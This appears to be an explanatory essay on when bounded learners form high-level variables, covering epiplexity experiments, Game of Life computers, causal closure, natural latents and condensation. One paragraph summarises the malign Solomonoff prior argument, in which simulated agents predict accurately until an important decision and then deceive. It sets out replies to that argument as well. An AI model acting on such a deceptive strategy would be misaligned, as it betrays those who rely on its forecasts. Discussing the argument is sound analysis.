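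With little compute, the network that predicted directly gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as compute increased. Beyond a threshold, the network that produced 16 rows gave the shorter description, and the best model's total description length and epiplexity both dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think this network had probably learned the short rule and was applying it repeatedly, while the direct network had learned a growing collection of moving patterns and collisions.

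A learner with limited compute accepts a longer description made of high-level objects when it doesn't have enough compute to run a shorter one. If it gets enough compute, it can drop those objects from its model.

The drop depended on the researchers giving the second type of network the intermediate rows as training targets. A learner that saw only the first and last rows would have had to work out for itself that there were steps in between.

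In chess, too, a short program can be much slower than a long one. A short program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but the search would take impossibly long. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. Its knowledge of openings and the relative values of pieces makes up for the search it can't complete.

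### When part of the state is hidden

Brute force becomes harder when the learner doesn't see the whole starting state. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five starting cells from the networks. The networks eventually predicted as well as possible, but the compute required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. That pattern fits a strategy of trying every combination of hidden values and ruling out those that contradict the cells seen so far. The measured epiplexity rose too, because the networks had to learn to infer the missing cells as well as apply the rule.

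Five hidden cells have 32 possible combinations. A learner that saw the ring of 1,000 cells through two sensors would face 2^1000 combinations, so it would need a method that takes less computation than checking each one, if such a method exists.

Such a method did exist in another experiment. Each sequence in the data came from a randomly chosen Markov chain with eight symbols, and was preceded by a table of the chain's transition probabilities with some entries missing. The networks used the entries they had and estimated the others from the sequence itself. They learned most when the table was only partly hidden, because they then needed to do both. The program that generated the data did no estimating, so the networks had learned a procedure that was not part of the process they were modelling.

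### How much structure, and of what kind

None of these measurements identifies the variables inside a network. Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity measures the amount of structural information regardless of its content. Higher epiplexity on rule 54 means the network absorbed more bits of structure, but those bits might describe gliders or something no person would recognise. Finzi and colleagues didn't look inside the networks for gliders.

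*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) gives another definition of epiplexity that comes closer to the content: the mutual information between an agent's internal state and a variable Z that describes the hidden structure of its environment. For rule 54, Z could be a list of the gliders in each row. But somebody has to supply that list, so the measure can test for human concepts only after a person has chosen them. When Z isn't available, the paper uses the measure based on description length instead.

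What a learner already knows also affects how much structure it has to acquire. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies epiplexity to markets, gives the example of a risk model that learns about financial crises from a simulator. If the model sees only the simulated prices, it has to discover their patterns itself. If it receives the simulator's code, the remaining epiplexity, or the structure it still has to learn, can collapse. Presumably the model also needs enough compute to use the code.

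Some evidence suggests that the structure is useful beyond the original task. In one experiment by Finzi and colleagues, some networks learned from chess records that gave the moves before the final board, and others from records that gave the final board first. The second order was harder to predict but had higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had learned from it were much better than the others at judging which side was ahead, and equally good at solving chess puzzles.

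*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports a similar link for text. Five language models were each trained on a different source, including Wikipedia and GitHub. Models trained on sources with higher estimated epiplexity tended to do better on seven general tests, with a correlation of 0.88. With only five sources, this is weak evidence (p = 0.05). Even stronger evidence of a correlation would show only that the networks' variables are reusable, not that they match human ones.

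The computation needed for the estimates is also falling. Finzi and colleagues describe the requential method as two to ten times slower than the simpler one, which needs only ordinary training. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports that the requential method takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training in a typical set-up. But *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method provides a signal that takes little computation and could steer a network towards more structure while it trains.

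### Ordinary data

Finzi and colleagues don't expect the drop in structure to be common outside simple automata. For natural data and realistic amounts of compute, they expect more compute to reveal more structure. A short program that simulated the laws of physics might in principle replace all of that structure, but no physical learner would have enough compute to run it.

Their estimates for ordinary data fit this expectation, though the estimates are partly based on it. Under a formula fitted to language model training, ten times as much compute raises the estimated epiplexity of a body of text by about 55% when compute is scarce. When compute is plentiful, the amount of text becomes the limit, and ten times as much text raises the estimate about fivefold. Such formulas describe smooth improvement, so they could not predict a sudden switch to a shorter program.

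With equal computing budgets, web text had more structural information (epiplexity) than chess games, and chess games had more than small photographs. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was noise, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. In all three, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the total information.

If the expectation is right, a more powerful learner is unlikely to drop concepts such as trees and people because it discovers that physics is simpler. It may still replace them with finer or more accurate high-level variables, which would also take more bits to describe. Epiplexity could therefore grow whether the model keeps human concepts and adds to them or moves away from them.

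### Charging for memory and time

Memory can be scarce even when computing time is not. *Getting the Picture* models an agent that describes what it sees with codewords but can hold only a few of them in working memory. By combining several codewords into one, the agent makes room for others and can reach conclusions in two steps that it could not reach in one. But it may also recognise parts of a picture without recognising the whole picture.

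A learner with limited memory can miss variables that are easy to describe. Suppose a learner sees random strings of 100 bits, each labeled with the parity of the same unknown subset of its bits. Describing the subset takes only 100 bits. A learner that can store a little over 100 examples, about 10,000 bits, can find the subset by solving a set of equations. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Ran Raz showing that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the string's length needs exponentially many examples. Parity was also the unusual conserved quantity in rule 150, and memory limits may be one reason people seldom think in terms of parity.

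A learner could also penalize memory use directly, ranking programs by their length plus their average memory use. The best-ranked program for predicting a gearbox would then track one angle per gear, unless the learner also had to predict the atoms.

Similar rules exist for time. The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, favours programs that are both short and fast. In effect, it adds a penalty of about one bit each time the running time doubles. This penalty is too small to justify defining gliders in the ring of 1,000 cells when the learner sees every cell. Running the rule for 10 million updates adds about 23 bits. A program that used gliders to avoid 99% of the work would save less than seven of them, but defining the gliders takes 200 bits.

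The speed prior's penalty is much larger for a learner that sees only two sensors. The program that lists all 2^1000 possible first rows would be penalised by at least 1,000 bits, so a 200-bit definition of gliders could be the better choice. But if the forecasts based on gliders were worse by 0.01 bits per reading, the 800-bit advantage would be gone after 80,000 readings, and the speed prior would again favour the impossibly slow program. A fixed time limit excludes that program however many readings arrive.

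Penalizing computation time more heavily would make a learner keep the gliders for longer, but it could also make the learner reject true theories. Simulating quantum mechanics on an ordinary computer seems to take exponential time, and physicists don't count that as evidence against it. A learner can avoid this conflict by treating the exact laws as probably true and using a faster approximation for forecasts. Its model then contains both the laws and the approximation, so it is longer than either alone.

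## When is a simulation inside the world modelled as a system of its own?

Most high-level theories are approximations, but a program on a working computer follows its own rules exactly. Anyone who knows the rule of the Game of Life can predict what a computer running it will display without knowing anything about the machine's circuits. A learner that predicts the display this way is modelling the simulation as a system of its own.

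### A screen that shows the Game of Life

Suppose a predictor watches a screen showing a 64-by-64 Life grid for 1,000 frames. Writing out every cell takes 4,096 bits per frame, or about 4.1 million bits in all. But a cell's next state depends only on whether it is live and how many of its eight neighbours are live. That makes 2 × 9 = 18 cases, so 18 bits specify the rule. Another 4,096 bits specify the first frame.

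If the computer's memory is faulty, the description also has to list the glitches. Suppose a random cell flips about once every 50 frames. It takes 12 bits to identify which of the 2^12 = 4,096 cells flipped, and about 7 more to state how many frames have passed since the last glitch. The 20 glitches in 1,000 frames therefore take about 380 bits. Later frames follow from the altered grid, so the description has to list each glitch only once, however far its effects spread.

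A hardware-level model would describe the processor, the memory and the program's machine code. The table is based on the assumptions that this description takes 10 million bits, an invented figure, and that the model predicts every glitch.

| Description | Total (bits) |
|---|---|
| Every cell of every frame | 4,096,000 |
| Life's rule, the first frame and 20 glitches | 4,494 |
| The hardware and the first frame | 10,004,096 |

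Even if the hardware model predicted every glitch perfectly, it would save only 19 bits per glitch. It would need more than half a million glitches to save as many bits as it takes to describe, which would take about five days at 60 frames a second. If cosmic rays cause the glitches, it would never save that many, because nothing in the machine can be used to predict them.

Including small facts about the hardware shortens the total description much sooner. If one worn-out memory cell causes all the glitches, a learner that has identified it needs 7 bits for each glitch instead of 19. Or suppose the program crashes whenever more than 1,500 cells are live, because its list of live cells is full. If this happens once in 100,000 frames on average, recording the time of each crash takes about 18 bits, so a 60-bit statement of the limit makes the total description shorter by the fourth crash.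 The program might also restart from a saved frame after a power cut, and a learner that has noticed this doesn't need 4,096 bits to describe a new first frame each time.

Keypresses have causes outside the computer. If a person can press a key to flip a cell, a complete model of the processor would include what the key does, but not when someone will press it. To predict the timing, the learner needs a model of the person or a camera that shows their hands.

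Now suppose a camera films the whole room. The learner can describe the screen with Life's rule and everything else with other rules, and lose no accuracy, if

I(future of the screen; past of the room | past of the screen) = 0

The room adds nothing to a forecast that already uses the screen's own past, so the screen has closure with respect to the room. A person at the keyboard makes the quantity positive. The model must then include a link between the person's hands and the screen, but it can still leave out the circuits.

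### Software without programmers

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas and colleagues define software by this kind of independence. When a script runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b, but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. A system runs software if it has a causally closed coarse-grained level, which one can control without regard to the details below it. The definition doesn't require that a person designed the system.

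In a Hopfield network that stores five patterns, for example, each neuron's chance of switching on depends on the other neurons only through five numbers, which measure how closely the current activity matches each pattern. These numbers are therefore closed, and memory retrieval counts as software running on the neurons.

A system can have several such levels at once. For example, a walker might move at random around a network of tightly connected communities, two with 10 nodes and three with 20. If the links within communities all have one strength and the links between them another, the walker's exact node within a community doesn't help predict which community comes next. The current community is therefore a closed variable, and so is its size. Simulations of refugee movements can use a similar shortcut. Under certain conditions, they can predict how many people will be at each location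 from the current numbers, without tracking individuals, so the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of locations rather than the number of people.

Rosas and colleagues consider causal closure necessary for software and explore what follows from treating it as sufficient too. That definition would be broad enough to count the gas in the Ehrenfest model as running software, because the number of molecules in each chamber is closed. Some closed variables do no computing at all, such as the parity of a row in the cellular automaton rule 60. Each cell's value contributes to two cells of the next row, so the parity is always even after the first step. Other examples rely on special assumptions. The energy of an Ising magnet is closed if rearranging the spins never changes it, but rearranging them can change it in a grid where only neighbours interact.

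An ordinary computer's closed level is easier to change than a gas's. Altering a small part of the computer's memory can replace the Game of Life with chess, while the circuits and the laws of physics stay the same. A learner that has modelled the first program still has to learn the second, though it can reuse what it knows about crashes and power cuts.

### A computer made of Life cells

Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that takes fewer bits than listing every data point. His simplest example is a picture of 900 dots in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, and random noise flips some of the dots. If the noise flips a quarter of them, listing the exceptions to the stripes takes about 730 bits, so mentioning the stripes still shortens the description. If it flips half of them, listing the exceptions takes all 900 bits,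 and the stripes no longer help.

Two observers can profit from different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on a simple pattern and allows for a certain rate of errors, while Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown makes fewer mistakes but does more work, and both get rich. On the Life screen, Jones would use Life's rule and expect a glitch about every 50 frames, while Brown would also track the worn-out memory cell. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* remarks that one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. Similarly, even Jones's noise takes few bits to model if the aim is to reproduce the screen's typical behaviour instead of one exact recording.

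Dennett's main example is a chess-playing computer built entirely from Life cells. Streams of gliders could serve as its memory tape, and a huge assembly of gliders and "eaters", shapes that destroy gliders and then repair themselves, could read the tape. He quotes the science writer William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10^13 cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide at one millimetre per cell.

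An observer could describe this machine as cells, as gliders and eaters, as symbols and machine states, or as a chess player. Someone who knows chess can guess the next move by working out what would be best for White. Predicting the move from the cells means following a few trillion of them for a few hundred thousand steps, or roughly 10^18 cell updates. The chess-based prediction is more likely to be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may hit and break the machine.

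Ghassaei (2020) describes several machines that enthusiasts have built in Life, including a Turing machine and the OTCA metapixel, a structure that behaves like one giant Life cell. An array of metapixels runs Life inside Life. Each metapixel spans 2,048 by 2,048 ordinary cells, so a 15 by 15 array contains about 944 million cells. One step of the larger game takes 35,328 ordinary steps.

This array shows how the ideal learner and the limited learner differ. Describing the first frame takes 225 bits to say which metapixels are live, plus at most 8.4 million bits for the designs of a live and a dead one. Listing every cell would take 944 million bits, so even an ideal learner that sees every cell would include the metapixels in its description. But it doesn't need to state the rule of the larger game, because the ordinary rule already produces every later state of the array. Computing one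 step of the larger game this way takes about 3.3 × 10^13 cell updates, whereas applying Life's rule directly to the metapixels takes 225, so a learner with limited computing power has a strong reason to model the larger game as a system of its own.

### Does a rock run Life too?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1980s that, under a suitable mapping, any ordinary object runs any program. A rock, for example, passes through many slightly different microscopic states. If we pair 1,000 successive states with the successive frames of a Life game, then under that mapping the rock has run Life for 1,000 frames. If we allow such mappings, every object contains every simulation, so there is nothing for a learner to discover.

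One reply is to measure the length of the mapping. A list that pairs 1,000 states of the rock with 1,000 frames needs 4.1 million bits for the frames alone. A shorter mapping could contain Life's rule and the first frame, which take 4,114 bits, and calculate the rest from them. The rock's state would then indicate only which frame is current. In both cases, knowing the state of the rock doesn't shorten the description of the frames.

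Knowing the state of a real computer greatly shortens the description of a grid it simulates. If the grid occupies 4,096 consecutive bits of memory, the starting address and the order of the cells, perhaps 100 bits in total, are enough to recover every frame, including any glitches. Martínez bases a criterion for real patterns on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of one thing given another. For a random first frame, this is about 100 bits given the computer's memory and over 4,000 given the state of a rock.

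Dennett makes a related point in a footnote. Someone could transmit a picture of 900 dots by naming it F and sending that letter. But a general system needs a name for each of the 2^900 possible pictures, so some names must be as long as the full list of dots.

The computer's mapping also works for events that never happened. If someone had flipped a bit in the computer's memory, the same mapping would have shown Life's rule acting on the altered grid. The rock's list has no entry for what would have happened if someone had warmed the rock by a degree. So the rock fails the intervention test that causal closure requires, as well as the length test.

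The length of a mapping does not settle every case. It depends on the programming language, which matters if the supposed computation is very short. A mapping that makes a rock run a two-bit counter for three steps takes only a few bits, and there may be no fact about whether the rock really counts. A short mapping can also be impossible to find. If a computer encrypts its memory with a 256-bit key, the mapping grows only by the key and a short decryption program. But without the key, a learner with realistic computing power can't tell well-encrypted memory from random bits. Rosas and colleagues leave the computational complexity of the mapping to future work, but when memory is encrypted, that complexity determines whether a learner can find the software.

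### What a screen and a keyboard can reveal

A learner that sees only the screen and the keypresses has no access to the memory. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study what such a learner could find out. They want to build efficient simulated worlds for testing AI agents before release. A simulated world for testing a simple robot, for example, doesn't need to include the quantum dynamics of the whole planet. The paper calls the statistical relationship between an agent's actions and its observations an *interface*, and any process that could generate it a *world model*.

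Many world models generate the same interface, and an agent with access only to that interface cannot tell them apart, however intelligent it is. For example, a Game of Life program produces the same frames whether it runs on silicon or brass gears, so a learner that sees only the screen can't discover which hardware is running it unless the hardware affects the screen.

The **epsilon-transducer** extends causal states to systems with inputs. It groups histories of actions and observations that give the same forecasts for every possible series of future actions. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri prove that merging the states that behave alike reduces any world model containing only information about the past to the epsilon-transducer, which is therefore the unique smallest model of this kind.

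Suppose the space bar pauses and restarts a Life program. Each state of the epsilon-transducer consists of the current grid and a bit recording whether the program is paused, and includes nothing about the transistors. If nothing in the grid would change even while the program runs, the screen looks the same however often someone presses the key, so the paused and running cases merge into one state.

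The theorem supports the idea that a good predictor will model the program rather than the machine, but it does not determine how the predictor stores that model. The states are unique only up to relabelling, so the learner's memory doesn't have to be organised as 64 rows of 64 cells. Pressure to save memory could also make a model harder to understand. A generalised world model that allows negative "probabilities" can always be shrunk to the fewest possible states, but nobody can simulate its hidden states step by step, and Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri describe it as opaque.

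Solomonoff induction keeps every program that fits the observations, and some of those programs may simulate another universe whose inhabitants simulate this one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that such inhabitants could influence the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates that specifying a universe that produces intelligent agents might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes. The agents could work out which part of their universe the program reads as output, predict accurately until an important decision depends on their predictions, and then give a false one. Their plan wouldn't make the program longer, because it would arise inside the simulation. The main reply is that the argument requires a lot of these agents and their universe. According to *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, the universe must be simple, produce intelligence fairly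 quickly and provide enough computing power for many simulations, and the agents must care about influencing other universes. The essay finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but concludes that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so agents inside a program could neither run it exactly nor simulate anyone who does.

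### Networks that predict automata and screens

Neural networks can learn the rule of a simulation from its frames. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) reports, among several examples, that LifeGPT, a 12-layer transformer, trained on 10,000 random Game of Life boards of 32 by 32 cells and then predicted the next state of 109 out of 110 new boards without error. AutomataGPT trained on about a million histories from 100 rules, and its one-step predictions were 98.5% accurate on rules it had never seen.

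Network design can matter more than size. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), standard networks scored 100 on an automaton with a known rule but between 18.9 and 85.6 on unseen worlds. The best of them had 925,000 parameters, while one with 6.58 million scored 52.7. A two-layer transformer's score rose from 25.8 to 99.9 when it also received the 3-by-3 neighbourhood from the last frame. Another design that favours local rules scored 100 with 3,800 parameters. The standard networks had more than enough parameters to store the rule but did not reliably learn it.

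*Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) proposes that transformers handle an unfamiliar cellular automaton rule in two stages. The network first gathers the cells that determine the next value, then finds earlier places in the history where the same arrangement occurred and checks what followed. The researchers tested this by blocking the network's attention to the relevant cells and by training probes, simple linear readouts of the network's internal activity, to recover the arrangement. The blocking experiments supported both stages. A network that works this way uses the automaton's own variables, the cell and its neighbourhood.

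A learner may also have to infer parts of a computation that it never observes. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tests this by hiding the outcomes of certain cell patterns throughout training. The network never receives a correction for a hidden cell, but a wrong guess there leads to errors in visible cells two or more steps later. As the title indicates, transformers can infer the hidden parts of the rule from these indirect errors.

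Two other projects apply the idea to ordinary computer screens. *NeuralOS* (2025) describes a network that predicts what an operating system will display. One part tracks the system's internal state from mouse movements, clicks, keypresses and earlier frames, and another part draws the next frame. *Neural Computers* (2026) presents similar prototypes for graphical screens and text commands, in which a single "runtime state" replaces the operating system and its programs. In both projects, the designers decided in advance that the network would have a separate state for the computer. Accurate screen predictions would not show whether that state contains recognisable variables, such as a list of open files.

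### An experiment on the nested case

In all of these experiments, the learner observes only the computation, never a larger world in which it must discover that one part is a computer.

A small version of Life inside Life could test this. Researchers could design an automaton of 128 by 128 cells in which each 8-by-8 block simulates one cell of a 16-by-16 inner automaton. The inner automaton would follow a different rule and advance one step for every 64 steps of the outer one. A network would see only the outer cells and have to predict them 64 steps later. Running the outer rule that far takes about a million cell updates, while one inner step takes 256, plus the computation needed to read the blocks and redraw them.

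Researchers could use a probe to check whether the network's activity encodes the larger cells. They should also run the probe on the raw input, since the larger cells may be easy to read there without any learning. They could then change the network's activity so that it encodes a different value for one larger cell. If the network uses the larger game to predict, its forecasts should change as the larger game's rule dictates.

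Rebuilding the same game from different machines would provide further evidence. A network with a separate model of the game should only need to learn how the new machines represent the larger cells, so it should adapt faster than a network that also has to learn the game itself. Stray cells could also break one of the machines. A good model would then use the outer rule for that block and the larger game's rule wherever the machines still worked.

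Repeating the experiment with different amounts of compute would test the limited-resources explanation. If it is right, the larger cells should appear in networks that have enough compute for a few hundred updates but not a million. They might disappear again in networks that can run the outer rule in full.

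## Must two good compressors find the same variables?

Limits on time and memory may lead one learner to use concepts such as gliders, temperatures or programs, but another learner might predict equally well with different concepts. The philosopher W. V. Quine popularised the worry that two theories can agree on every observation and still have quite different internal structures. Several theorems rule this out, but only under conditions that a preference for short descriptions does not guarantee.

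### Simplicity depends on the language

Suppose two learners both use Solomonoff induction but measure description length in different programming languages, and translating in either direction takes a 500-bit program. A description's length can then differ by up to 500 bits between the languages. If one description is more than 1,000 bits shorter than another in one language, it is also shorter in the other, but a smaller gap can reverse. For any string, someone could design a universal language that reserves a single bit as that string's program.

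More data often removes such differences. A learner whose language already has a word for a species of tree would use it from the start, and a learner that has to define the species would do the same once it had seen enough of the trees for the definition to shorten its description of the data by more than the definition's own length.

Data can't distinguish between programs that make the same predictions. A learner could describe a gear by its speed and temperature, or by two weighted sums of them from which it can calculate both. Every new observation takes the same number of bits to encode either way, so any difference in length between the two programs never changes. If two learners use different languages, and each language makes a different program 30 bits shorter, each learner gives its shorter program about a billion times the weight of the other, however much data it sees. A theorem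 that good compressors find the same variables therefore needs some condition on the variables themselves.

### Natural latents

A *latent variable* is one that a model uses to explain the observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one learner's latent variable must be a function of another's. Their two learners, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. The answer depends on two properties:

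- *Mediation.* A variable mediates if X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. It then accounts for everything the two observations have in common.
- *Redundancy.* A variable is redundant if one can work it out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A **natural latent** is a variable with both properties. The central theorem states that any variable that mediates determines every variable that is redundant.

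To see why, suppose that M mediates and R is redundant, and fix a value of M. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so the value of R calculated from X₁ is independent of the value calculated from X₂. But these two values are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. R therefore has a single value for each value of M, so M determines R.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant, so any mediating variable Bob uses determines it. Alice doesn't need to know anything else about how Bob thinks. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each determines the other, and the two differ only in their labels. If Bob's variable only mediates, Alice's may not determine it, because Bob's may contain information that Alice's lacks.

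No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, or he could use X₂. Alice therefore needs a variable that she could calculate from either observation alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two chunks some distance apart gives nearly the same temperature, so the temperature is redundant. Chaos has erased any other connection between the chunks, so their molecules are independent given the temperature, which means the temperature also mediates. Bob might instead describe the gas by the velocity of every molecule in one chunk. His list also mediates, and he can calculate the temperature from it.

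However, a natural latent need not resemble a human concept. Suppose two strings of 1,000 random bits always have the same parity but are otherwise unrelated. Their parity is an exact natural latent, because either string determines it and the strings are independent given it. A natural latent can also be large. Two copies of a million-bit file have one that is a million bits long.

### How good is the approximation?

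Real variables rarely have both properties exactly. The error in mediation is the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share given the variable, and the error in redundancy is the uncertainty about the variable that remains after seeing only one observation. If M has a mediation error of ε and R has a redundancy error of at most δ, then

H(R|M) ≤ ε + 2δ

Unlike the telephone theorem, which describes infinite distances, this inequality applies to any two observations.

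Wentworth and Lorell test the theorem on 2,000 tosses of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bias mediates exactly between the first 1,000 tosses and the second 1,000. The majority in the first batch, meaning the side that came up more often, is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, which make up 6% of the possibilities and give either majority about equally often. The theorem then implies that the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and the actual figure is about 0.04.

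The majority is not a natural latent, though, because it accounts for less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. Carol could report the share of heads in the first batch more precisely, but her report would then be harder to predict from the second batch.

| What Carol reports about the first batch | Uncertainty about it given the second batch (bits) | Shared information it leaves out (bits) |
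|---|---|---|
| Which side came up more often | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| The share of heads to the nearest tenth | 0.46 | 0.9 |
| The share of heads to the nearest hundredth | 2.8 | Under 0.1 |

None of these reports makes both errors small. With more tosses, the batches would agree more often about the nearest tenth but would also share more information about later digits. Errors of this size matter less when the shared quantity has many digits. A chunk of gas with 10^20 molecules determines the temperature to roughly one part in 10^10, or about 33 bits, so an error of a bit or so affects only the last digit.

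Sometimes even a rough natural latent is hard to find. An exact one exists only if the observations are independent given some quantity that can be determined with certainty from each one. The coin toss and the friend's unreliable report share 0.531 bits, but only a constant can be determined with certainty from both, and a constant accounts for none of the shared information. The toss mediates but isn't redundant, because the report leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it.

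How the observations are grouped also matters. A single roll of a die gives little information about the die's bias, and the error bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500, each of which gives a good estimate of the bias.

### Two inductors in a bar

The two researchers also proved a version for individual strings, with Kolmogorov complexity in place of entropy. In their illustration, the customer and the bartender in a foreign bar are both Solomonoff inductors. The customer points at a stranger's drink and asks for one of those. If the bartender sorts drinks by strength and the customer sorts them by colour, the customer may get something unexpected, and the two can't exchange enough examples to compare their whole systems of categories.

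Suppose a full description of any drink of this kind takes 6,000 bits. A recipe common to all of them accounts for 1,000, and the remaining 5,000 describe details such as the position of each bubble. Describing two such drinks together takes at least 11,000 bits. An inductor has several ways to split its descriptions into a common part and a separate part for each drink.

| Common part | Bits for both drinks | Bits for the second drink alone |
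|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| The recipe | 11,000 | 6,000 |
| The recipe and every detail of the first drink | 11,000 | 11,000 |

Only the recipe gives the shortest description both of the pair and of each drink alone. These two requirements correspond to mediation and redundancy. By the theorem, a short program can convert between any two strings that meet both requirements. The customer and the bartender therefore have nearly the same recipe in mind, even if they write it differently.

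When there are several kinds of drink, each inductor searches for a grouping in which the drinks in each group have a natural latent and different groups share no information. At most one such grouping exists, because any two drinks that share information must go in the same group.

The story assumes that both inductors already divide the room into the same individual drinks and use the same universal computer. If their computers differ, the length of a translator between them becomes part of the error, so the result again depends on the choice of language. All drinks share some information, such as being liquids in containers, so the groups can be independent only given background knowledge that both inductors have. The theorem also does not show that such recipes exist in any realistic data.

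### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but people organise what they know into many. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published *condensation*, a theory of how to divide a description into parts so that answering a question requires reading only the relevant ones.

Suppose three trees in a grove belong to the same species. Naming the species takes 10 bits, and describing each tree's own details takes another 30. Someone may ask about any one tree, any two or all three, and we want to answer each time by reading as few bits as possible.

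| How the description is organised | Bits read for one tree | For two trees | For all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete file for each tree | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| One compressed file for the grove | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A file for the species and one for each tree's details | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Least possible | 40 | 70 | 100 |

The single compressed file and the separate files score equally well for a learner that minimises total length. Condensation requires the species file because only that arrangement is as short as possible for every question.

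In the formal version, the answers to the questions are random variables X₁, X₂ and so on. For each set A of questions there may be a latent variable Y_A, which the reader consults whenever a question in A comes up. The score for a set S of questions is

the sum of H(Y_A | every Y_B whose set B strictly contains A), over all sets A that overlap S

The reader always has the more general files when opening a more specific one, so repeating their contents does not raise the score. By Shannon's theorem, the score is at least the entropy of the answers in S. A condensation is *perfect* if it reaches this minimum for every S, which makes it the best arrangement no matter how often each question comes up.

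By Eisenstat's objectivity theorem, two perfect condensations of the same variables correspond to each other. For any set A, Y_A and all the more general latent variables above it together determine the matching combination in the other condensation, and vice versa. Individual files can still differ. One learner might repeat the species name in each tree's file and another might not, but a tree's file and the species file together hold the same information in both cases. A more general version covers imperfect condensations, in which some information may have leaked into neighbouring files.

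The species in this example is also a natural latent, since any tree reveals it and the trees are independent given it. Any natural latent gives a condensation with one general file and a specific file for each observation, though with a somewhat larger error. Conversely, we can collect every latent variable in a good condensation that bears on more than one observation. The observations are independent given this collection, but working it out may take all but one of them, whereas any single observation reveals a natural latent.

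Some data have no good condensation. One example is two independent random bits and a third that records whether they differ, which is the variable that caused trouble for Ruthenis. If only the first two bits have files, a reader must read two bits to learn the third. If each bit has its own file, a question about all three requires reading three bits, although the answer contains only two bits of information. Any other arrangement is also inefficient for some question.

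The theory also leaves out computation. It counts only the reading, however much work the reader needs to turn the files into an answer. The reason to expect good condensations in real minds therefore differs from the one in the experiments on epiplexity. *Condensation and relevance* describes the benefit as local relevance, meaning that a small piece of the description can answer a typical question at a glance. For example, a minus sign shows at once that a number is negative, whereas the quality of a painting is spread over the whole canvas.

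Ordinary compression can work against this. If half of all days are sunny and the rest are split equally between cloudy and rainy, the code words 0, 10 and 11 are optimal, and each day has its own word. If all three are equally common, each day contains 1.585 bits, and an optimal code has to mix several days together. The same problem affects a version of condensation that uses actual string lengths. A single coin toss takes one whole bit to record, even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, so knowing the bias appears to save nothing. *Condensation and relevance* suggests either grouping tosses or letting symbols have fractional lengths, but does not fully work out the second idea.

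### When the correspondence is looser

Perfect condensation requires every shared variable to be readable from any single observation it affects, which is rarely possible. *Research directions in condensation* proposes a weaker condition, *almost perfect condensation*, which requires only that any sufficiently large set of those observations revein the variable. Suppose each observation is the sum of rolling two dice from a bag of dice with unknown biases. No single sum reveals the bias of either die, but enough sums involving the same die reveal that die's bias.

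Two learners with such condensations should have variables that match one to one if the variables are also well separated, meaning that any two of them affect sufficiently different sets of observations. Without this separation, each of one learner's variables should still be determined by a small group of the other's. *Research directions in condensation* gives these results without proofs and says they need better examples.

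A random walk illustrates the looser correspondence. A walker moves one step left or right each second. One learner might summarise the path by the walker's position halfway through, then at the middle of each half, and so on. Another could divide the time at slightly different points. Both summaries have the structure that condensation requires, but they may share almost no variables. If one learner records the position at second 512 and the other records it at seconds 508 and 516, the second learner's records only narrow the position at second 512 down to a few possibilities.

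The theory has a similar difficulty with ordinary objects, because it does not yet handle intermediate scales well. In a picture, one variable might give the rough shape of a tree and another the shape of a branch. If the branch is small, a viewer can infer the tree's shape without seeing the branch, so the two variables separate cleanly. But a branch that makes up a third of the tree affects what the viewer can infer about the whole. It is also an open question what the theory implies about two different renormalization schemes for an Ising model near its critical temperature.

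### A theorem about simple functions

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove that a bias towards simple functions can lead a network to the hidden variables that generated its data. Data alone can't identify these variables, because one can convert any set of hidden variables into independent bell-curve variables, rotate those, and convert them back. The new variables have the same distribution as the originals and explain the observations equally well.

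In the model, the world has d hidden bits, and a one-to-one function maps them to a string of observed bits, which is usually much longer. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, any function of the bits is a weighted sum of products of bits, such as x₁x₂x₃. The *degree* of a function is the number of bits in its longest product, so x₁x₂x₃ has degree 3. The learner prefers the solution to its tasks with the lowest total degree, counting every function it computes along the way.

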